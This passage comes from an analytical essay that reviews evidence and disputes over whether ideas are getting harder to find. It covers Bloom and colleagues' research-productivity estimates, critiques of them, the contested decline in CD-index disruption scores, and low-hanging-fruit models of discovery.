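Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer's central chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To estimate the effective number of researchers, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then divide by the wage. This number rose by a factor of 18, so research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, fell to an eighteenth of its starting level. Over 43 years, it fell by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years.

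The factor of 18 depends on which research counts. Many of these firms also worked on things other than chips, and semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, research productivity falls by a factor of 8. A broader count gives a factor of 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

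Transistors may also be the wrong thing to count. Clancy cites an objection by Kressel, who agrees that doubling their number has become harder but points out that engineers also improve chips in other ways, such as making them use less energy. If more of the research now goes into those improvements, dividing the growth in transistors by total research effort understates how productive the researchers are.

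### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the growth in average yields on American farms, after smoothing out the effects of weather. Yields of these crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The narrow count of research covers only work on the seeds, such as breeding and genetic modification, and the broad count adds crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. For corn, narrow research rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. On the broad count, it fell by a factor of 12. Cotton was the only one of the four crops whose research productivity rose on the broad count.

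For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by absolute gains instead of percentage growth, because American life expectancy has risen steadily by about 1.8 years a decade since 1950, which is a falling percentage. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has little trend, while the effective number of researchers in the drug industry rose ninefold from 1970. New drugs per effective researcher fell to an eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of that level by 2014.

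Bloom and colleagues also estimate how many years of life people gained from lower mortality from cancer and heart disease. Research spending on each disease is hard to find, so they use the number of publications or clinical trials as the input. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that figure had fallen to just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and they suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder.

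I put less weight on the disease estimates than on the drug approvals. If researchers now split the same work into more papers, measured input rises and measured productivity falls, even though the research itself hasn't changed. Deaths from heart disease also fall when fewer people smoke, regardless of what cardiologists discover.

For the American economy, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity. The input is national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Divided by the wage, this investment has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in input, and slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for less than a factor of two. At this rate, the economy has to double its research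 effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Finally, Bloom and colleagues look at publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, market value or employment as a sign of new ideas. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell by an average factor of 9. This is probably the weakest of their cases, because a successful young company grows quickly on a small research budget and thirty years later usually grows slowly on a large one. Each company's research productivity would then fall as it aged, even if companies of any given age were as productive as ever.

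The table gives the main results, with β from the 2017 working paper. Bloom and colleagues don't calculate β for medicine because they measure progress there in absolute units.

| Case | Period | Research input rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
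| Corn, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Corn, broad count | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, broad count | 1969–2009 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 11 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, broad count | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 (a rise) | −0.9 |
| Wheat, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Wheat, broad count | 1969–2009 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
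| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | none |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 1.1 |

### Why β differs so much

Research productivity fell by similar factors in chips and soybeans on the narrow count, yet the difficulty exponent, β, is 0.2 for chips and 6.3 for soybeans. The exponents differ because β compares the fall in research productivity with the progress made over the same period. Bloom and colleagues estimate it by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth rate. For chips, that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the American economy, it is about 5% divided by about 1.5%, which is more than 3.

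The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Soybean yields less than doubled over forty years, though research productivity fell by about as much as it did for chips. The exponent β measures how steeply research productivity falls as a field advances. It is 0.2 for transistors, so each doubling raises the number of researchers needed for the next by about 15%. For the economy as a whole, β is 3.4, and each doubling of productivity raises the number needed more than tenfold. For corn yields, β is 7.2, and the increase is nearly 150-fold.

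Some of the difference in β comes from the choice of units. Suppose a chip with a hundred times as many transistors is only ten times as useful. Measuring usefulness instead of transistors would halve the growth rate and double β to 0.4, though the engineers and their work would be the same. Ranking fields by β is therefore risky, as is using one field's β for another. Physics has no natural unit, so one could get almost any β for it by choosing a suitable scale.

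### Do the cases depend on how one defines an idea?

In 2021, Alexey Guzey, an independent writer on science, published *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* with Rischel and other co-authors. They object first to Bloom et al.'s definition of an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the research productivity of chip engineers would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

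Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the definition of progress to suit the history. Life expectancy rose by steady absolute amounts, so Bloom and colleagues counted absolute gains. Crop yields rose in a similar way, but for those they counted percentage gains. On this view, choosing a definition under which progress has been steady guarantees that measured research productivity falls when the number of researchers rises, regardless of actual progress.

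For chips, the measured fall in research productivity reflects only the rise in research input, because Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate of 35% a year. In the other cases, changes in output growth also matter. On the narrow count, research input rose by the same factor for corn and soybeans, but research productivity fell nearly three times as far for corn because its yield growth did worse.

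Measuring absolute gains doesn't eliminate the decline in most of the other cases either. The absolute gain per researcher falls when β is above 1, as it is for the American economy and for every crop except cotton on the broad count. On that count, research on corn rose more than fivefold, while yields kept rising by roughly the same number of bushels each year. For listed firms, β is close to 1, so each effective researcher is associated with about the same absolute increase in sales as before. Chips are the only case in which measuring absolute gains turns a steep fall into a very large rise.

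The estimated trend in medical research productivity can also change from falling to rising, but this takes a more unusual assumption. Guzey and colleagues argue that adding a year of life should take more ideas as people live longer, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. Assuming that life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, they calculate that research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. That may be the right way to count ideas, but needing more of them for each extra year of life is still bad news for anyone who funds medical research to extend lives.

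Guzey and colleagues' second objection is to using total factor productivity as a measure of progress. In the United States, it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though income per person had doubled. The measure also misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia, which may reduce measured output by replacing encyclopedias that people used to buy.

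They are right that this is a poor measure of innovation over a decade or in a single country. Mismeasurement is a less plausible explanation for the whole American decline. Research input is 23 times what it was in the 1930s, so if research productivity had stayed constant, the economy's productivity would now be growing 23 times as fast as it did then. Twenty-three times the long-run average of 1.5% is about 35% a year, which would mean the whole economy was improving as fast as computer chips.

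Guzey and colleagues then try to show that the estimate for chips is fragile. They start from the narrower factor of 8 and halve it, assuming that much semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells. They divide the resulting 4 by another 4 because the best engineers may have moved into software, then halve the result because old companies are slow and bureaucratic. That leaves half as many relevant researchers as in 1971. They call the exercise hypothetical and think it implausible that the number stayed constant.

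The first adjustment removes research unrelated to Moore's law, which is reasonable if the share it removes is right. But if chip companies have less talented engineers and more bureaucracy, each researcher does produce less. These changes could explain the fall in research productivity without problems having become harder, but they don't show that productivity didn't fall.

Bloom and colleagues already adjust for talent by dividing research spending by wages, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay differs enough to reflect differences in talent. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned about $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average male graduate.

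Their most important objection is that each technology may run into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new ones that are just as easy to improve. Engineers in 1900 might have found mechanical gears harder and harder to improve, but they could not have inferred anything about transistors from that. Bloom said much the same in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, and asked whether enough new fields were appearing to compensate. He and his colleagues answer this with figures for the whole economy, so their answer depends on total factor productivity. Clancy notes that the medical cases also help a little, because the years of life saved come from successive new kinds of treatment.

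Bloom and colleagues also used the case studies to test a narrower claim, made in some economists' models, that the number of products grows with the number of researchers, leaving research effort and productivity constant for each product. Bloom and colleagues found that effort per product rose steeply. Guzey and colleagues accept that this largely refutes those models, though they doubt that many people believed them. They quote Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for his theory of growth through ideas, conceding in 2018 that there must be "some kind of diminishing returns".

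Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021, and Guzey and colleagues published the reply with the critique. Bloom and colleagues repeat that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. They argue that if some quantities have grown only linearly while research effort grew exponentially, exponential growth is even harder to achieve. They also ask whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was no higher in 2005 than in 1975. Their reply is convincing on percentages, but they do not defend total factor productivity as a measure of innovation.

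Clancy finds that the two sides largely agree about the data. In most technologies, a constant research effort, measured in effective researchers, hasn't produced constant percentage growth. He adds that studies of companies in China and Germany give the same result as the American study. He illustrates the remaining dispute with American corn, whose yield rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008. Because the yield rose from about 100 bushels to about 150, annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas became harder to find, while others would say they didn't, because the yield rose by the same amount each year.

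Clancy's example assumes constant research effort, and he says American agricultural research was roughly constant in those years. But research on corn alone rose several-fold between 1969 and 2009, according to Bloom and colleagues. The absolute gain per researcher is constant if we count all agricultural research, but it falls if we count only research on corn. So people who agree on what an idea is can still disagree about the trend, because they count different researchers.

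### What if ideas are fine and growth is the problem?

A newer challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), whose *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine, producing ideas through research and using those ideas to grow. They measure ideas by counting patents.

They find that the average number of patents per unit of research input is rising, and that a given percentage increase in research brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. The relationship between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labour productivity has stayed fairly steady, but the average growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

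Suppose a typical firm's productivity used to grow by 3% a year, with one percentage point associated with new patents and two with everything else. Now it grows by 1.5%, with one point associated with patents and half a point with everything else. If research input hasn't changed, dividing total growth by input makes research productivity appear to have halved, even though the firm's research contributes as much as before and only the growth from everything else has fallen.

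A 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk* gives more detail from an earlier draft of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, but the ratio varies so much that the rise is uncertain. Breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled. A breakthrough patent's text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and the top 5% by this measure include patents for the telephone and the typewriter.

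The essay attributes the slowdown to markets. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It suggests market power, regulation and poor financing as possible causes. The explanation affects whether policy should aim to add researchers. If lower output per researcher is the main constraint on growth, more researchers, including artificial ones, would relieve it, as the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes. They would help much less if existing good ideas aren't spreading.

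These findings contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests. Fort and colleagues relate growth in productivity to growth in patents. If a firm files 100 patents every year, its annual count doesn't grow, and its accumulated stock grows by a smaller percentage each year. To keep getting the same growth from its patents, the firm has to file more every year, which generally takes more research. So exponential growth can require ever more researchers even if each produces as many patents as before.

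The main disagreement is therefore over what counts as an idea, and a patent isn't obviously a constant unit. Firms will file more patents for the same inventions if lawyers advise them to split each invention into several applications, or if they want patents mainly to keep rivals away. Bloom and colleagues cite a 1994 summary by the economist Zvi Griliches of earlier studies that found patents per research dollar were falling. That trend has since reversed, which could mean that researchers have become more productive or that firms have changed what they patent.

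The breakthrough measure deals with some of this, because splitting an ordinary invention into ten patents shouldn't produce a breakthrough. But its score depends on how closely later patents resemble an earlier one, so it may favour subjects in which firms later filed many patents. By contrast, stock market reactions suggest that the average patent is worth less than it used to be, according to *Asterisk*. The essay takes this as further evidence of poor markets, in which firms make better inventions but earn less from them. The decline could equally mean that the average patent now contains a smaller idea.

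### From technology to basic science

The argument about markets has little bearing on physics. The discovery of neutrino oscillations counts as progress even if nobody can sell it, and the physicists who compared Nobel discoveries judged their importance to science. Even if poor markets explain all of the slowdown in firms, they can't explain why physicists preferred the discoveries of the 1920s to those of the 1980s. A rising number of patents doesn't count against that judgement either, because most discoveries in basic research are never patented.

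Moore's law is also a poor comparison for physics. Its research productivity falls only when progress is measured as percentage growth, while counts of great discoveries measure absolute progress. Crops and new drugs are closer comparisons, since the absolute gain per researcher fell in most of those cases. Those declines make a similar one in physics less surprising, but plant breeders and drug companies pursue much the same goal for decades, whereas physicists can turn to new questions when the old ones become too hard. Bloom and colleagues can use data on the whole economy to check whether new technologies make up for falling productivity in old ones, but basic science has no equivalent measure of total output.

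Some researchers try to avoid this problem by counting famous scientists, including those who opened new fields. Clancy describes a study by Cauwels and Sornette, who used two reference works to count exceptional scientists in physics and the life sciences since 1750. The number per capita rose until about 1950 and has fallen since. But recognition takes time, and teams now make many discoveries that no single person gets credit for, so part of the fall may come from how reference works record science.

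Technology also depends on basic science, so it is hard to treat the two as separate evidence. Chip makers use results from physics and materials science that they didn't pay for. Bloom and colleagues note that such help raises measured research productivity, so it could create a false decline only if it was greater in earlier years, and they know of no evidence that it was. But if basic science has slowed, we would expect it to have helped more in earlier years, and part of the decline in technology could then result from the decline in physics.

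## Do publication and citation records show a decline?

The simplest count, papers per author, shows no decline. In Clancy's chart, it stayed at about two throughout the twentieth century. If every paper contained the same amount of progress, research productivity would have been constant too.

Papers differ enormously in what they contain. Rutherford's announcement of the atomic nucleus counts as one paper, and so does a routine measurement that nobody uses. Researchers can also split their results into more papers, just as firms can split inventions into more patents. If researchers publish as often as before but learn half as much each time, the number of papers per author stays the same even though progress per author halves.

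Because papers per author have hardly changed, a fall in what the average paper contributes would mean that the average author contributes less, by a similar proportion. The best-known attempt to find out whether the average paper contributes less relies on citations.

### The CD index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption") in 2017. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite the paper and stop citing the work it built on. If it makes the earlier work more useful, they should cite both. The formula is:

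CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work. The score runs from −1, for a work that only consolidates, to 1, for one that only disrupts. Most studies count citations from the first five years after publication.

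If six later papers cite only the work, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models that people then stopped citing. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it made the theorems behind it more useful. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

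Now suppose that a database has lost the list of references for the work that scored 0.4. With no references on record, j and k are both zero. All eight papers that cite the work now count towards i, and its score becomes 8/8, or exactly 1. Any work without recorded references gets this score if even one later paper cites it, which puts it well above Watson and Crick. (If nobody cites it, the score is undefined.)

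### The fall reported in 2023

The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* traces the index's fame to a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Michael Park, then a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become much less disruptive. Politicians and officials in Washington took up the finding.

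The main analysis of papers covered about 25 million published between 1945 and 2010, taken from Web of Science, a commercial database. The average score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The patent scores began in 1980 and had fallen by between 79% and 92% by 2010, depending on the technology. Most of the fall came early in each series, and in the physical sciences it was much slower after about 1980.

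Physicists could still have been making disruptive discoveries when the average score was 0. The number of high-scoring papers stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew many times over. This resembles the steady flow of first-rate discoveries from a growing workforce that Rescher described, and it would imply a steep fall in such discoveries per researcher. But the count of high scores includes every work that scored 1 only because its references were missing.

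### How many references were missing?

Vincent Holst and his co-authors argue that missing references caused most of the fall. *Nature* published their criticism on 12 August 2026, together with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. Earlier versions of both texts give the detailed calculations.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the data behind the 2023 study. The study's calculations included these works, but its graphs of the score distribution omitted them because a bug in the plotting software dropped the highest values.

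Papers with missing references make up only about 4% of the total, but ordinary scores are so close to zero that these papers can noticeably raise the average. If a third of the papers from an early year have lost their references and so score 1, and the rest average zero, that year's average is 0.33. If only 2% of papers from a later year have lost theirs, the average is 0.02. The graph then shows a collapse in disruption even though the research has not changed.

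Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. When they removed all works with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents. The same happened in a separate collection of papers from the American Physical Society, which is probably the most relevant test for physics.

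Holst and colleagues also repeated the 2023 study's statistical adjustment for changes such as longer reference lists, but added a variable for whether a work had any references on record. This reduced the estimated fall since 1944 from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers in the SciSciNet database, and the estimated fall since 1980 from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents.

### What still divides the two sides

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, ran the critics' model on their own data. They found a fall of 0.155 for patents, almost the same as the critics' 0.16. For papers, they found a fall of 0.082 in Web of Science, about twice what Holst and colleagues found in SciSciNet.

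Park and colleagues call this decline large because it is close to the gap between the average paper's score (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper's score (0.131). The comparison is fair, but it also shows how poorly the index separates great work from ordinary work, since that gap is less than a tenth of a point on a scale two points long. They also stress that the decline is statistically significant, but almost any trend would be with more than 20 million papers.

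Their better evidence is an analysis that leaves out every paper without references. Even in SciSciNet, the database the critics prefer, the average paper's percentile rank for disruptiveness fell by about 15.5 points between 1945 and 2010. The trend in the physical sciences was a decline of about a quarter of a point a year, or 16 points over the period. Papers with no recorded references can't explain this fall, although papers with incomplete reference lists might.

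Much of the remaining dispute is about the databases. Park and colleagues say that works without references are nearly three times as common in SciSciNet as in Web of Science, and that a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could check weren't research. They found millions of editorials, obituaries and reviews, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss. The share of such material among journal items fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which would produce an apparent decline in disruption even if the records contained no errors.

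They also point out that the 100 papers in the critics' sample came from SciSciNet. Web of Science contained 48 of them and had references for 45. The other three would not have qualified for the 2023 study because two weren't in English and one wasn't a research article. So we can't infer from this sample that 93% of the 970,000 papers in the original data had lost their references. This objection doesn't apply to the patents, because both sides used the same patent database.

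According to The Economist, Holst says his group reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and found that the criticism holds there too, while Funk says they did so improperly. The database's licence prevented Park and colleagues from publishing the records for individual papers, and they say the critics never asked for them. Anyone with a licence could settle much of this dispute by drawing a random sample from the 970,000 papers and reading the originals.

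The two sides also disagree about whether to keep works that really have no references. Park and colleagues want to keep them because some founded new subjects, including the 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement. That is a good reason to keep such papers, but not papers whose references are missing from a database.

Holst and colleagues compared real citation networks with scrambled ones, in which each work keeps its number of references and citations but a computer shuffles which work cites which. They found nearly the same decline in both, and conclude that researchers' choices about what to cite can't have caused it. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves k almost unchanged, so much of the trend remains. When they drop k and use (i − j) / (i + j), the average falls in the real network but stays flat in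 the scrambled one.

This reply doesn't rule out missing references as an explanation. In a scrambled network, hardly anyone cites both a work and its references, so nearly every work scores about 1, whether or not it has a reference list. In the real network, works without references still score 1 while the others score less, so the average falls as missing references become rarer. But even after excluding works without references, Park and colleagues find that this measure declines by 16 percentile points in Web of Science and nearly 10 in SciSciNet.

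The two sides seem further apart in their public statements than in their calculations. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, gives the title of the published criticism as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", which is milder than the earlier title. But it also quotes Vincent Ginis, who led the research, as saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears, though he adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, quotes him as saying that the decline is still large. Both sides are describing the same adjusted fall for papers, which is between 0.04 and 0.08, depending on the database.

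### Patents from before 1976

*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) restores the missing patent references. The 2023 study ignored citations to any patent older than 1976, when the machine-readable records begin. For example, one American patent issued in 1980 cites 13 patents from between 1958 and 1974, but has no references in the study's data. The data do include all 11 patents cited by a patent issued in 2003, which date from 1987 or later.

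In the study's data, 38% of patents from 1980 have no references. In reality less than 2% had none, so hardly any of these patents can be pioneering inventions with nothing to cite. When Macher and colleagues restored the older citations, the average score for 1980 fell from 0.39 to 0.09, while scores for recent years barely changed. The missing citations accounted for 88% of the decline between 1980 and 2010.

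Macher and colleagues then produced similar slumps by ignoring all citations to patents from before 1986, or from before 1996. In both cases, the average score again started high and dropped steeply in the years after the cut-off.

These results also cast doubt on the fall of about 0.16 that Holst's and Park's groups both found for patents after adjusting for those with no recorded references. A patent from 1980 might cite five others but have only one on record, and its index score would still be too high after that adjustment. With the missing citations restored, the average in 1980 was only 0.09, which leaves much less room for a fall.

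Since about 2001, a change in American law has let inventors cite published patent applications as well as granted patents, and leaving out those citations makes recent patents look more disruptive than they are. After Macher and colleagues corrected for this too, the average score declined slightly between 1980 and 2016 and was fairly stable after 2005. The number of highly disruptive patents more than doubled over the same period, with an almost twentyfold rise in information technology and no clear change in mechanical engineering. Missing data therefore seems to partly explain why the number of highly disruptive patents had appeared constant.

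### Longer reference lists

Even with complete records, there would still be a problem, because authors now cite more than they used to. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As reference lists get longer, more papers cite a work's references without citing the work itself, so k grows.

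In the earlier example, i was 6, j was 2 and k was 2, which gave a score of 0.4. If k rises to 14, the score drops to 4/22, or 0.18, even though i and j, which count the eight papers that cite the work, haven't changed. If k keeps growing, the score approaches zero.

The 2023 study tried to correct for this by subtracting each paper's number of references from its k. Petersen and colleagues show that this correction does little, because k depends on the number of later papers multiplied by the number of references in each, so it can be far larger than one paper's own reference list. For example, subtracting 30 references from a k of 2,000 leaves 1,970.

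Between 2011 and 2015, the journal *PNAS* published some articles in a longer, online-only format that otherwise differed little from its ordinary one. Petersen and colleagues also compared articles in the two formats and concluded that longer reference lists lower the score.

Finally, they analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, leaving out those with fewer than 10 references. After allowing for longer reference lists, they found a slight rise in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015, too small to matter. The main limitation is the period they studied, because most of the reported decline in the disruptiveness of papers happened before 1980. Their result is good evidence that disruption didn't collapse in recent decades, but it doesn't cover the decades after the Second World War.

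A growing k pulls positive and negative scores towards zero, but it can't turn a positive score into a negative one. Counting the share of papers with scores above zero therefore avoids part of the problem. In one study of 41 million papers, that share fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. But longer reference lists also make a later paper more likely to cite both a work and one of its references, which raises j and can make the score negative. The share is a better measure than the average, but citation inflation can still distort it.

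### Do a hundred studies settle it?

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on trends in disruption. Most of them report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-authored the list, so it isn't an independent assessment, though it does include studies that contradict their findings.

The agreement among so many studies is less impressive than it seems. Wu and colleagues found the studies mainly by looking for work that cites four papers on the CD index, so most use that index or something close to it. Many also draw on the same few databases. If those databases lack more references for old papers than for new ones, dozens of studies will repeat the same error. One of the studies covers 647,000 papers in American Physical Society journals and finds a steady decline since the 1940s, but Holst and colleagues found that the decline in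 those journals almost disappeared once they removed papers that scored 1.

Disruption rose, against the general decline, in artificial intelligence research after 2014 and in fetal surgery. Wu and colleagues argue that a data error alone wouldn't produce increases in young or fast-changing fields. These increases suggest that the index measures something real, but we can't tell from them how much of the long decline in other fields is real.

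Studies that don't use citations are more useful as a check. Bowen and colleagues analysed the wording of American patents and found that the patents' average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Macher and colleagues found a much gentler decline, and missing citations can't explain the difference. Other studies on the list find declines in cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, but these have little bearing on whether physicists discover less than they used to.

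### Topics and the age of citations

The 2023 study also divided the number of different words in titles by the total number of words, and found that this ratio fell by at least three quarters in every field of science between 1945 and 2010. But the ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows. Ten thousand titles contain ten times as many words as a thousand, but not ten times as many different words, because common terms recur.

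Staša Milojević, an information scientist, avoided this problem in a 2015 study of about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. She took the same number of articles from each period and counted the distinct phrases in their titles to measure how many topics they covered. Growth in this number didn't always coincide with growth in publication. So publishing more papers hasn't reliably widened the range of topics, although a count of topics doesn't measure how much researchers learned about each one.

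Clancy reports that the share of citations going to recent work has fallen. If new results were as useful as ever, one would expect that share to hold steady. Park and colleagues, using a different measure, find that the average age of a paper's references rose by about 13 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

This could happen without any decline in the quality of new work. If the number of papers published each year grows by 5% annually, about 39% of all papers are less than ten years old. If growth slows to 3%, the proportion falls to about 26%, and recent work will probably receive a smaller share of citations because it makes up less of the literature. Researchers may also cite older work because they are older themselves, or because, as Johan Chu and James Evans argue, researchers in large fields keep citing the same famous papers.

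The 2023 study found that inventors were also citing older patents. But if its records went back only to 1976, a patent from 1980 could have no recorded reference more than four years old, while one from 2010 could have references 34 years old. The average age would rise even if inventors' habits never changed. Citations from patents to scientific papers don't have this problem, and Clancy reports that the share of these going to recent papers has fallen too. Inventors have little reason to follow academic fashions in what they cite, so this is some evidence that new science has become less useful to them relative to old science. It could also mean that new science now takes longer to apply.

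## Are easy discoveries running out?

Citation records are consistent with a decline in what the average researcher contributes, but they don't show what would cause one. The most common explanation is that people tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so earlier researchers picked the "low-hanging fruit." The remaining discoveries are harder on average, so an equally able researcher who works equally hard achieves less.

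Easy discoveries run out first even if nobody knows in advance which problems are easy, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. Suppose a field starts with 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and researchers make one attempt at each unsolved problem every year. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success on an easy problem and a 5% chance on a hard one. In the first year, 27.5% of attempts succeed. By the sixth year, one or two easy problems and about 39 hard ones remain, and only about 7% of attempts succeed.

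### Foragers around a camp

Scott Alexander (2022), in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, compares scientists to foragers who have just set up camp. On the first day, the land around the camp is untouched and yields 100 points an hour, so a forager who gathers for all twelve hours of daylight collects 1,200 points. Later, the land near the camp is bare and the land six hours away is half depleted. A forager who walks there has six hours left to gather at 50 points an hour, and collects 300 points.

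A researcher's output can fall for two separate reasons. She may need more of her working life to learn what others already know, and the time she has left for research may yield fewer discoveries. If learning takes half her working life and the remaining time is half as productive, her output falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

The model also explains why amateurs used to make more discoveries. When the camp is new, a weaver who forages for two hours a day finds about a sixth as much as a full-time forager. Once the nearby land is 99% depleted, she collects 2 points, while a full-time forager collects 450 from half-depleted land three hours' walk away, which the weaver can't reach in her two hours.

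The most brilliant scientists are like tall foragers who can reach fruit that everyone else left behind, so the decline should be slower for them. A new field is like a cave full of mushrooms discovered beside the camp, which makes foraging easy again for a while. Alexander's example is machine learning, which Newton and Einstein couldn't have worked on because they had no computers. He expected people to make major discoveries in it at a younger age than in older fields, but couldn't tell whether they do, because the winners of its main prizes had long careers behind them.

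Other explanations fit much of the same history. Amateurs may have disappeared because universities and journals shut them out, and young scientists may get less credit because older ones run the laboratories. Alexander guesses, without offering a calculation, that the trends are about 75% mechanical and 25% political.

### Measuring how hard things are to find

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, tried to measure the depletion directly. He chose three kinds of discovery that are easy to count and have been made for centuries: minor planets (mostly asteroids), mammal species and chemical elements. For each, he assumed that size indicates how easy something is to find. Large asteroids and mammals are easier to notice than small ones, while heavy elements tend to be rare or unstable. He then averaged the size of each year's discoveries and fitted an exponential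 decay curve.

| Discovery | Period | Measure of ease | Decay rate per year | Time for ease to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | Diameter | 0.0250 | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | Body weight | 0.0258 | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | Inverse of atomic weight | 0.00748 | 93 years | 35% |

Arbesman models the rate of discovery as scientific output, or effort, multiplied by ease. If ease halves every 27 years, effort has to double in the same time to keep the rate of discovery constant. That could explain why zoologists have described new mammals at a fairly steady rate of about 250 a decade.

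The curves show that people generally found the most conspicuous things first, which is a premise of the low-hanging-fruit argument. They are much weaker evidence about research productivity, because Arbesman didn't count how many people were looking. The curve for minor planets fits best by far, but the total number known grew roughly exponentially even as their average diameter shrank, because better telescopes made small ones easier to find than large ones had once been.

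Atomic weight understates how much harder new elements have become to find. Hennig Brand isolated phosphorus in 1669 by boiling down urine. Making element 117, first reported in 2010, took an American reactor to produce berkelium and an accelerator in Russia to bombard it with calcium. Judged by atomic weight, element 117 was only nine or ten times harder to find than phosphorus. The true ratio must be far higher, so the slow decay in ease of discovery for elements is probably due more to the use of atomic weight as the measure than to chemistry itself.

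In some subjects, people have already found everything, so adding researchers would not lead to more discoveries. Arbesman's example is the major organs of the human body. Ivar Sandström discovered the last of them, the parathyroid gland, in 1880.

### Is fundamental physics nearly finished?

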